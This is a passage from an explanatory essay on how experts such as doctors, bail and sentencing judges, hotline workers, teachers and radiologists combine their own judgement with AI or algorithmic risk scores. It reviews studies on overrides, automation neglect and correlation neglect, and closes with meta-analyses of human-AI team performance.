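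The rule can also change the work it leaves to people. In the fact-checking experiment, participants were expected to get only about 64% of the uncertain statements right, compared with 73.5% overall. A doctor who sees only uncertain cases would be wrong more often, wait longer to learn the answer, and have fewer clear cases for comparison. She may also tire sooner and lose skill over time. In the invented infection example, if her accuracy on uncertain cases fell from 70% to 55%, the total correct would drop from 850 to 790, no better than the AI alone. Participants in the experiment judged only eight statements under each policy, so the accurate predictions don't show that V(x) would stay the same for years.

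Researchers have begun to study rules for experts whose accuracy changes, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). An institution learns how well people decide only from the cases it gives them, a difficulty that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for in its method. Once the AI decides every case where it is confident, nobody finds out whether doctors have become better or worse at those cases. A hospital that may lawfully automate them could still send a random few percent to doctors, without telling the doctors which cases these are. The doctors would keep seeing ordinary patients, and the hospital could check V(x) and the AI's calibration against the results.

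## Whether experts know things the model does not

A doctor can be right to override a tool when she has learned something at the bedside that the tool lacks, but if she only thinks she has, she will override it just as confidently and make the decision worse. Asking her doesn't reveal which has happened, so researchers have used records from hospitals, courts and a child protection hotline to try to tell the two cases apart.

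### Why disagreement proves little

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing a defendant before trial, but the judge jails him. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether the score was right. If the judge releases someone the score recommended jailing, the outcome becomes known. The court's records therefore show how the judge's lenient overrides turned out, but not her harsh ones.

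A judge may also override an algorithm whose prediction she accepts, because she has a different threshold for release. If she disputes the prediction, she may be right. Huang and colleagues point out that departing from an algorithm is not necessarily an error when the expert has private information.

Comparing accuracy also doesn't show whether experts have information the model lacks. An expert can notice a relevant fact that the model lacks and still be less accurate because they weigh everything else inconsistently.

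### Swapping the expert's predictions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can detect an expert's extra information even if she is inconsistent. It works as follows:

1. Pair up past cases that have the same values, or nearly the same, on every input the model uses.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Count the errors again.
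4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If an expert knows nothing beyond the model's inputs, swapping her predictions between two cases with identical inputs should make no difference. If such swaps nearly always add errors, she was using other information to tell the cases apart. Formally, the test looks for evidence against the hypothesis Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, which means that once the inputs X are known, the expert's prediction Ŷ gives no further information about the outcome Y.

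Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for nine inputs, including blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

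| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Share of patients needing admission who get it | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Those the doctors chose** | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| **Score above 1** | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| **Score above 2** | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| **Score above 7** | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than any of these simple rules, mostly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need it. Yet they passed the test. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. The swap changed nothing in the other 956, because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had treated them alike. If the doctors had been guessing, a swap would have been equally likely to add or remove errors in each of those 44 pairs, and it would add errors in 42 or more of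 them less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors' readiness to admit patients cannot explain the result, because a swap leaves the number of admissions unchanged.

The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the score's nine inputs. But a hospital could add them to the score. The test shows that no model using only those nine inputs could capture everything the doctors knew. It leaves open whether a model with the patient's full record could.

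Part of the 42-to-2 result may also come from what happened after admission. Only admitted patients can get urgent hospital treatment, so if two patients had the same bleeding, the admitted one could be treated and count as a correct admission, while the other could recover at home and count as a correct discharge. Alur and colleagues think this problem is much reduced because a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decides on treatment, and because they could see which discharged patients came back. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome.

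### Bail judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges make bail decisions more accurate when they override an algorithm's recommendations. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

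To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers relied on the judges' rotation, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. A lenient judge and a strict one therefore saw similar defendants. If the lenient judge released nearly everyone with a low score, the researchers could use her results to estimate how the people the strict judge jailed would probably have behaved. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Without such a method, the records would have been consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

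They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking and overrode it only because she was more lenient would do exactly as well as the rule.

The judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and 69% (with a standard error of 14 points) were less accurate than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm but were no more experienced than their colleagues. More skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as less skilled ones.

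To find out what the more skilled judges were adding, Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate them and another to imitate the less skilled judges, giving both models only the facts the algorithm used. The two models performed almost identically. The more skilled judges did better than the model of them, and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups probably came from how they used information the algorithm did not use.

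The less skilled judges were more reluctant than the skilled ones to release defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

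Judges overrode some recommendations for reasons unrelated to the defendant. After less skilled judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The skilled judges' release rate hardly changed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, so the overrides they temporarily gave up had apparently carried little information.

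These results are strong evidence against leaving bail to the judge's discretion, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to notice anything in person, unlike a nurse who spends the night beside an infant. The skilled judges also ordered drug and alcohol conditions more often and cash bail less often. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, part of these judges' success came from helping defendants rather than knowing who was risky.

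### Overrides that pursue another goal

Bail judges in that city may by law consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can also consider how much blame a defendant deserves, so their overrides are harder to interpret. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia courts, which began using a risk score for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The state hoped to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison.

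The risk score influenced judges. Stevenson and Doleac's working paper (2019) compared otherwise very similar defendants just on either side of the cut-off for a low-risk recommendation. Those who just qualified received sentences about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison, and the published paper found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

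Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. According to Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix (2023), young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones with the same risk score, the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines and the same judge. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think prison is the wrong response. Counting that leniency as a prediction error would understate what the judge knows.

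The same comparison shows that Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants. Controlling for a second risk score that included race as a predictor did not remove the gap. An organisation that assumes every override reflects either private information or a legitimate goal would miss this possible sign of bias.

The score predicted reoffending only weakly. If one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the first had the higher score only 58% of the time. A more elaborate model using more data raised this to 59%. An expert who knows more could improve on a weak model, but the model's weakness may also mean that nobody can predict the outcome well.

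### A fault in a child protection score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 that predicts, from public records, whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. A technical fault then fed some wrong values into the model, often zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The county later calculated the correct scores, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to check whether the workers had noticed the errors.

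Workers often noticed when a score was too low. When they saw a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the system flagged cases for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they overrode some of the mistaken flags.

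The workers could see the county's records, including the correct values of facts that had reached the model as zeros. Some of what they knew was missing from the model only because it had malfunctioned. They could also draw on what the caller said, and the study can't show how much each source contributed. The study measures their success mainly against the corrected score, so it can't show that they would improve on a model that was working properly.

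Organisations have a reason to keep people who can catch a malfunction, and to let them see the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the workers they studied had learned to read those records before the score existed. Someone who starts the job with a score already on the screen might not develop the same skill.

### What emerges during a consultation

A study of video consultations comes closer to the everyday case of a doctor talking to a patient. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2025), Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic in the United States. The patients had common complaints such as coughs, sore eyes and urinary symptoms. Before the doctor spoke to each patient, an AI system asked the patient roughly 25 questions, checked the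 medical record and recommended a diagnosis, tests and treatment.

The doctor and the AI agreed in 57% of visits. Experienced physicians judged the AI's decisions better in 21% of all visits and the doctor's better in 11%. The gap was widest for urinary symptoms, where the AI did better in 41% of visits and the doctor in 9%. One common fault was that the doctor treated a patient with repeated urinary infections without ordering a urine culture. In those cases the doctor differed from the AI because they had left out a step, not because they knew more.

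The raters gave reasons for 111 disagreements in which at least one side's decision was inadequate or potentially harmful. They preferred the AI in 71 and the doctor in 40. In about a tenth of the 111, the doctor did better because they had information the AI lacked. Some patients told the doctor something different from what they had typed, such as mentioning a recent COVID-19 infection. In other cases the doctor could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, for instance when a red eye was a burst blood vessel. Doctors also did better by avoiding needless trips to the emergency department, which may have required sounder judgement more than new facts.

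K Health, the company that makes the AI system, funded the study, and its employees helped analyse the data and carry out the ratings. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. They also rewarded decisions that followed guidelines, which suits a system partly built from guideline rules. They had only transcripts of the visits, so they could have missed things the doctor saw. The study left out 133 visits in which the system withheld its advice because it was unsure how urgent the case was, and doctors may have had more to add in those visits. The study also can't show how often doctors knowingly overrode the AI, because they had to scroll down to find its recommendations and may not have read them.

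Even so, the study suggests when a doctor might have information the AI lacks. She can best claim to have it when the patient changes the story or the examination contradicts the form, but not when she has the same answers as the AI and simply prefers another drug.

### How an organisation could audit its overrides

An organisation can run its own version of the swap test. Suppose a clinic asks a doctor to write down each patient's chance of a urinary infection before she sees the AI tool's result, and sends every patient's urine for culture. It then pairs patients for whom the tool gave the same output but the doctor gave different estimates. In 100 of these pairs, exactly one patient turns out to be infected. If the doctor's estimates added nothing to the tool's output, she would have given the infected patient the higher estimate in about 50 of those pairs. She would reach 60 or more by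 chance only about 3% of the time, so a count of 70 would be good evidence that she adds information.

Using estimates instead of prescriptions keeps her treatment threshold from affecting the result. But pairing patients by the tool's output alone also gives her credit for using recorded facts better than the tool does. To isolate information that only she has, the clinic would have to match patients on all the tool's inputs, which becomes impractical when there are hundreds. When there are that many inputs, Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on the recorded facts and another on the same facts plus the expert's prediction, then checking whether the second predicts new cases better.

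A doctor who passes the test may still introduce more errors than she corrects when she overrides the tool. The clinic could then use a formula to combine her estimate with the tool's, or ask her to override it only for certain reasons.

Experts' reasons for overriding the model are worth recording at the time. On a short form, the expert could mark whether they had a new fact, suspected an error in the data, weighed a known fact differently, or was pursuing another goal. The clinic could then compare results for each reason. If overrides based on "takes blood thinners" keep proving right, that fact should be added to the model's inputs, and if those based on "no telephone number" don't, staff should stop using that reason. Overrides made for another goal, such as leniency towards the young, need a separate review because a prediction score can't show whether the goal is justified.

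The audit is harder when the decision itself hides or changes the outcome. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, an audit can use the differences between strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the swap test to college advisers, who try to help students as well as predict how they will do. It checks whether advisers' actions are linked to students' later results in ways the administrative data cannot explain. Such a link is necessary for well-targeted help but doesn't prove it, because advice may improve results even if advisers choose students at random.

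Auditing individual experts takes more data than the few hundred cases Grove and Meehl expected. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and its estimates were still too imprecise to rank individual judges reliably. Skill did persist, in that judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. A court could therefore know that some of its judges add information long before it could identify them, and seniority would not help it guess which ones. It can learn sooner which reasons for overriding the model hold up, because it can pool cases with the same reason across all its judges.

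## Whether experts can tell good AI output from bad

An expert with useful information of her own must still decide how much weight to give the AI's output before anyone knows the right answer. Experts, including doctors, have barely adjusted their judgments in some experiments when a sound AI result should have changed their minds, and in others have accepted AI output that they had the means to recognise as wrong.

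### Doctors who discounted a sound AI result

The infection tool in the earlier examples comes from an experiment that Huang and colleagues ran at the end of 2025 with 372 family doctors from more than a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics. Each doctor read six descriptions of women with urinary symptoms, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The doctor then saw a test result and answered both questions again. The result came from the AI tool for about half of the doctors, chosen at random, and from a dipstick for the others. The researchers gave both tests the same accuracy, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so a doctor who cared only about accuracy would have responded to both in the same way.

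Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result. The average change was 7.6 points (41%) smaller after an AI result. Much of the gap came from doctors who ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34% of doctors changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

Before the experiment, the doctors put the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%. They did not overestimate it, and the AI tool's reported accuracy was higher than those estimates. When asked what they had considered, doctors who ignored the tool were more likely to say that they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very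 rare in Denmark. The two groups prescribed antibiotics at similar rates in their real practices, and neither age nor familiarity with generative AI made a clear difference.

A doctor could have had a good reason to discount the tool. It used the patient's history, part of which she had already read, such as whether the patient had diabetes. If she suspected that the AI's result partly repeated what she knew, she was right to adjust her judgment less. A later part of the experiment suggests that few doctors reasoned this way.

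### Equal steps up and down

A negative result from this tool is more informative than a positive one, so it should change a doctor's estimate more. The doctors accounted for the difference between positive and negative results when using the dipstick but not when using the AI. The table converts the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated into probabilities for a doctor whose initial estimate is 50%.

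| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| **Bayes' rule** | 67% | 25% |
| **Doctors with the dipstick** | 68% | 23% |
| **All doctors with the AI tool** | 65% | 35% |
| **Only those who used the AI tool** | 71% | 30% |

Some doctors ignored a positive AI result and others overreacted to it, and the average response looks almost perfect only because these errors offset each other. After a negative result, even the doctors who used the tool adjusted their judgments too little.

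Huang and colleagues think the doctors lacked a rule of thumb. Doctors learn in training that a dipstick showing no white blood cells helps rule out an infection. Nobody had taught them a similar rule for the new tool, and they could not work one out from the sensitivity and specificity figures alone. General distrust of the tool fits the results less well, since the doctors who used it gave its positive results at least full weight.

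The error affected treatment. When doctors had planned to prescribe antibiotics, a negative dipstick result changed their minds in 40% of cases, and a negative AI result did so about 15 percentage points less often. Overall, doctors prescribed 31% more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, though that difference could be due to chance. Prescribing after positive results did not clearly differ. Doctors who give an AI tool too little weight may treat more patients, because they discount its negative results. The patients were imaginary and had no true infection status, so the experiment can't show which prescriptions were mistakes.

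### Counting the same evidence twice

The doctors then judged three more patients, all with mild symptoms. For each patient, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told about half the doctors that the AI had used the dipstick result, and told the rest that it had not.

Doctors should have changed their estimates more when the AI had not already used the dipstick result. In one version, the dipstick had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, so a positive result multiplied the odds of infection by 1.4. A doctor who starts at 50% and sees positive results from both the dipstick and the AI should go to 74% if the AI has not used the dipstick, but only to 67% if it has, because the dipstick then adds no new information. Yet doctors in both groups changed their estimates by about 21 points on average. They were treating overlapping evidence as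 independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

Some doctors also prescribed antibiotics more often when they saw a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. In mild cases, they prescribed antibiotics about 8.5% of the time when they saw only a positive AI result, and almost twice as often when the same doctors also saw the positive dipstick. This comparison covers only 130 decisions, and the doctors always saw the combined results later in the survey, so the order may have contributed to the increase.

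More than three-quarters of the doctors thought it was important to see the dipstick result separately, yet fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. They seem to have believed that the result added information beyond the AI's output. Suspected overlap between the two is unlikely to explain why doctors discounted the AI earlier, since they made no allowance for overlap when the researchers pointed it out.

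The tool was hypothetical, and the doctors saw it only once, for about 20 minutes. Their reactions are a guide to how doctors respond in the first weeks of a new system, but experience could make them more or less sceptical.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of mistakes among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI system's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information.

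The AI model CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. Most of the radiologists would have improved by copying it, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the model was very confident and made the radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain, which suggests that AI predictions may do harm in ambiguous cases.

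Unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't explain this. The researchers had shown the radiologists its test results and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% later described it as inaccurate. The radiologists moved towards its predictions, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, giving AI too little weight relative to one's own information. The opposite, giving it too much weight, is automation bias.

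Correlation neglect made the diagnoses worse. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect alone could not have caused this harm, because a radiologist who adjusts in the right direction, but too little, still gains something from the AI.

Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, or odds of three to two. Taken alone, the AI's output would triple the odds, but it rests entirely on the same shadow, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats it as new evidence, she goes to 82%. If she gives it half its weight, by multiplying the odds by the square root of three, she goes to 72%, which is still too high even though she has given the output less weight than it would deserve on its own.

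CheXpert dates from 2019, and current models are better. But a radiologist could still count evidence twice, because a better model that reads the same image uses much of the same evidence she does.

### Teachers who let a harsh mark stand

Marking schoolwork is less dangerous than reading X-rays, but it allows a cleaner test of over-reliance because researchers can make the right answer obvious. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one student's exercise, which already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

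The mark was always wrong. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version, with four of the five questions answered correctly, and a 2 in the lenient version, with one answered correctly. A list showed which answers were right, so a teacher could check the mark with a simple sum. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' own marks and the mark the student deserved.

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from AI |
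|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh (5 instead of 8)** | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| **Too lenient (5 instead of 2)** | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error in the harsh version by 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label had no statistically significant effect. That estimate is imprecise, but a direct comparison confirmed that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

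The label mattered less than the table as a whole might suggest. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have been 3 points out, so on average teachers removed only about half of a harsh error and even less of a lenient one, whoever had supposedly made it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect teachers' own marking standards, since every group saw a suggested mark before marking the work.

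Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of a competent AI, but their evidence is inconsistent. They report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, yet they explain the harsh result by saying the AI label was associated with higher ratings of ability. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The study is better evidence that the asymmetry exists than of what causes it.

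The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and no clear effect on older, less qualified or less confident ones. The estimates overlap, so these differences are uncertain, but they give schools no reason to assume that their keenest users of AI will supervise it best. The label affected teachers even though they were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all.

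### Doctors who kept following meaningless labels

An expert might do better if she could see the results of following the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 physicians recruited online. For each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, the doctor decided whether to give a drug still under development and immediately found out whether the patient recovered. The doctors were told that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels had nothing to do with how well the drug worked.

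In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 (70 minus 20) in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
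|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug, "high sensitivity"** | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| **Working drug, "low sensitivity"** | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| **Useless drug, "high sensitivity"** | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| **Useless drug, "low sensitivity"** | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The doctors made the labels harder to disprove by following them. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 "high sensitivity" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and to about 17 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but a doctor who remembered only the number of recoveries would have thought the labels were right. Even a statistician could not have ruled out a 20-point difference between the groups from so few patients. The doctors knew nothing about how the AI had been tested. If they assumed its developers had tested it on thousands of patients, they had some reason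 to keep believing it.

That defence doesn't work for the useless drug. The average doctor saw about 24 of 34 treated patients recover, and about 18 of 26 untreated ones. These rates are nearly the same, which is strong evidence that the drug doesn't deserve a rating of 68. Doctors also gave the drug a lower rating for "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered just as often. Some doctors may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%, but that can't explain the lower rating.

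The experiments can't show whether the doctors believed the labels because they came from AI, since nobody saw the same labels from another source. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that was not described as AI-based, so people may trust any official-looking category. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not significantly affect whom they treated.

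### Nurses who lost an ability they had

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested AI predictions that ranged from accurate to badly misleading. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a percentage showing the predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant vital signs, or with both the percentage and the notes.

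*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop means a nurse's ratings no longer separate the two groups at all, and a larger drop means she worries more about the safe patients than about the emergencies. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

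Without the algorithm, participants easily handled some of the cases it got wrong. They had the skill to correct the AI but did not apply that skill after seeing a misleading prediction. This suggests that an expert and a model with different strengths will not automatically cover each other's weaknesses.

Bad predictions hurt participants' performance more than good ones improved it, but the tool could still help overall if enough of its predictions were good. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the tool would break even when about 64% were good. A hospital would still want to know which patients received the bad predictions. Most participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting a misleading prediction.

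### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different situations.

| | When experts saw the AI's output | What they could check it against | What they knew about the AI | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Huang and colleagues** | After giving their own estimate | Nothing that would settle the case | Approved, with stated error rates | Informative by design |
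| **Agarwal and colleagues** | With the X-ray, though some had already judged it without AI | The X-ray and sometimes the history | Test results and 50 examples | Better than most participants |
| **Goulas and colleagues** | With the student's work | A list of correct answers | Nothing about its accuracy | Always wrong |
| **Vinas and colleagues** | Before choosing a treatment | Recoveries among 60 patients | Nothing about its accuracy | Always wrong |
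| **Morey and colleagues** | With the patient's data | Vital signs | That it was an early warning tool | From accurate to misleading |

An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can detect over-reliance but not under-reliance. Huang and colleagues could detect both errors because they compared the doctors' estimates with Bayes' rule. None of the five experiments shows how often experts make either error in ordinary work.

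The experiments also compared AI with different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Danish doctors gave an AI tool less weight than a familiar dipstick test, and the Greek teachers deferred to AI more than to a colleague.

Some of the remaining difference may depend on whether people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The Danish doctors committed to a number before they saw the AI's result, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The teachers saw the suggested mark along with the work and may have used it as their starting point. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed also formed an opinion first, and in two of the three departments they rarely changed it. But neither the Danish nor the Greek experiment varied the order, so this explanation is untested.

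Experts made mistakes even when they could check the output. The teachers had the easiest check and still left much of the error uncorrected. An expert has to suspect a problem before she looks for one, and a mark of 5 out of 10 does not look suspicious. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had a much harder check because they had to compare recovery rates in four groups of patients from memory. The Danish doctors could not check the output conclusively, so they had to rely on the stated error rates and their general opinion of such tools.

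How the AI is described may also affect how much experts trust it. The Danish doctors had a reason for caution because they were told the tool had a 40% false-alarm rate. Vinas and colleagues told their doctors nothing about errors, and they think the doctors probably assumed that someone had validated the system. But favourable test results don't guarantee trust, since the radiologists received them and still gave the AI too little weight.

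The direction of the error also affected what experts did. The teachers deferred more to AI than to a colleague only when the mark was too low, and the Danish doctors neglected the AI mainly when it pointed away from infection. The doctors' behavior looks more like a missing rule of thumb than a tendency to believe bad news from a machine more readily than good news, because they moved about equally far in both directions. The nursing participants made both kinds of error, mistaking emergencies for safe cases and safe cases for emergencies. A hospital should therefore measure its staff's errors in each direction separately instead of assuming that they lean one way.

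### Why general advice about trust cannot fix both errors

Suppose an expert and an AI system disagree about 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. The table shows what happens if she defers to the AI more or less often, and if she learns to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

| How often she defers to the AI | Right AI answers she rejects | Wrong AI answers she accepts | Cases she gets right |
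|---|---|---|---|
| **20% of the time** | 48 | 8 | 44 |
| **50% of the time** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **80% of the time** | 12 | 32 | 56 |
| **80% when it is right, 30% when it is wrong** | 12 | 12 | 76 |

In the first three rows she can't tell which answers are good, so trusting the AI more reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. She still gets more answers right overall, because the AI is right more often than she is. She would do better still by always deferring, which gives 60 right answers, but then she would contribute nothing to these cases. The last row is the only one where both errors are less common than when she defers half the time.

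The experiments suggest that a general instruction to trust AI more, or less, would correct some errors and cause others. Telling the Danish doctors to trust the AI more might persuade the third who ignored it to use it, but it would also encourage those who already gave its positive results too much weight. Telling the radiologist who saw the faint shadow to give the AI full weight would move her estimate from 72% to 82%, further from the correct 60%. Telling teachers to distrust AI would help when every mark is wrong, but in a school where most marks are right, it would lead them to change some correct marks to wrong ones.

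Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, similarly argues in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She says they also need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

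## What makes experts do better or worse with AI

Telling experts to trust AI more, or to trust it less, mostly replaces one kind of error with another. To improve decisions, an organisation has to change something else, such as when experts see the AI's output, what form it takes, or whether they later learn if their own judgement or the AI's output was correct. Researchers have run enough experiments on people working with AI to calculate average results, which show how well the usual arrangement works without such changes.

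### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Most tasks asked people to choose between fixed options, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Given the dates, almost all of the AI must have been older than GPT-4.

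Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across such different tasks using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the pair usually fell short of complementarity.

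The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team in the review had used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
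| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. They did not test this, but it would explain why adding a person to the AI improved results on the bird task but worsened them on the hotel review task.

The *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and colleagues relied mainly on this meta-analysis to argue that human supervision worsens results when the AI is better than the human. The −0.54 supports that argument, but the people in these experiments were mostly taking advice from older systems, which differs from checking the finished work of a much stronger one. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide little evidence about selective automation.

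Two later reviews looked only at medicine. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu and three co-authors, 2025; abstract reproduced in Fitton, 2025) covered 52 clinical studies. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians gain more than senior ones.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that compared clinicians who used language models with clinicians who did not. A search up to June 2025 found only ten that qualified, so even the newest models in the review are well over a year old. Two studies of diagnosis and treatment scores showed an average gain of 4.9 percentage points, but a new study's result would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. The combined result of two other studies, on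 diagnostic accuracy, was too imprecise to show whether the models helped. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of the documents contained factual errors, and the models saved no time overall.

### Finding out who was right

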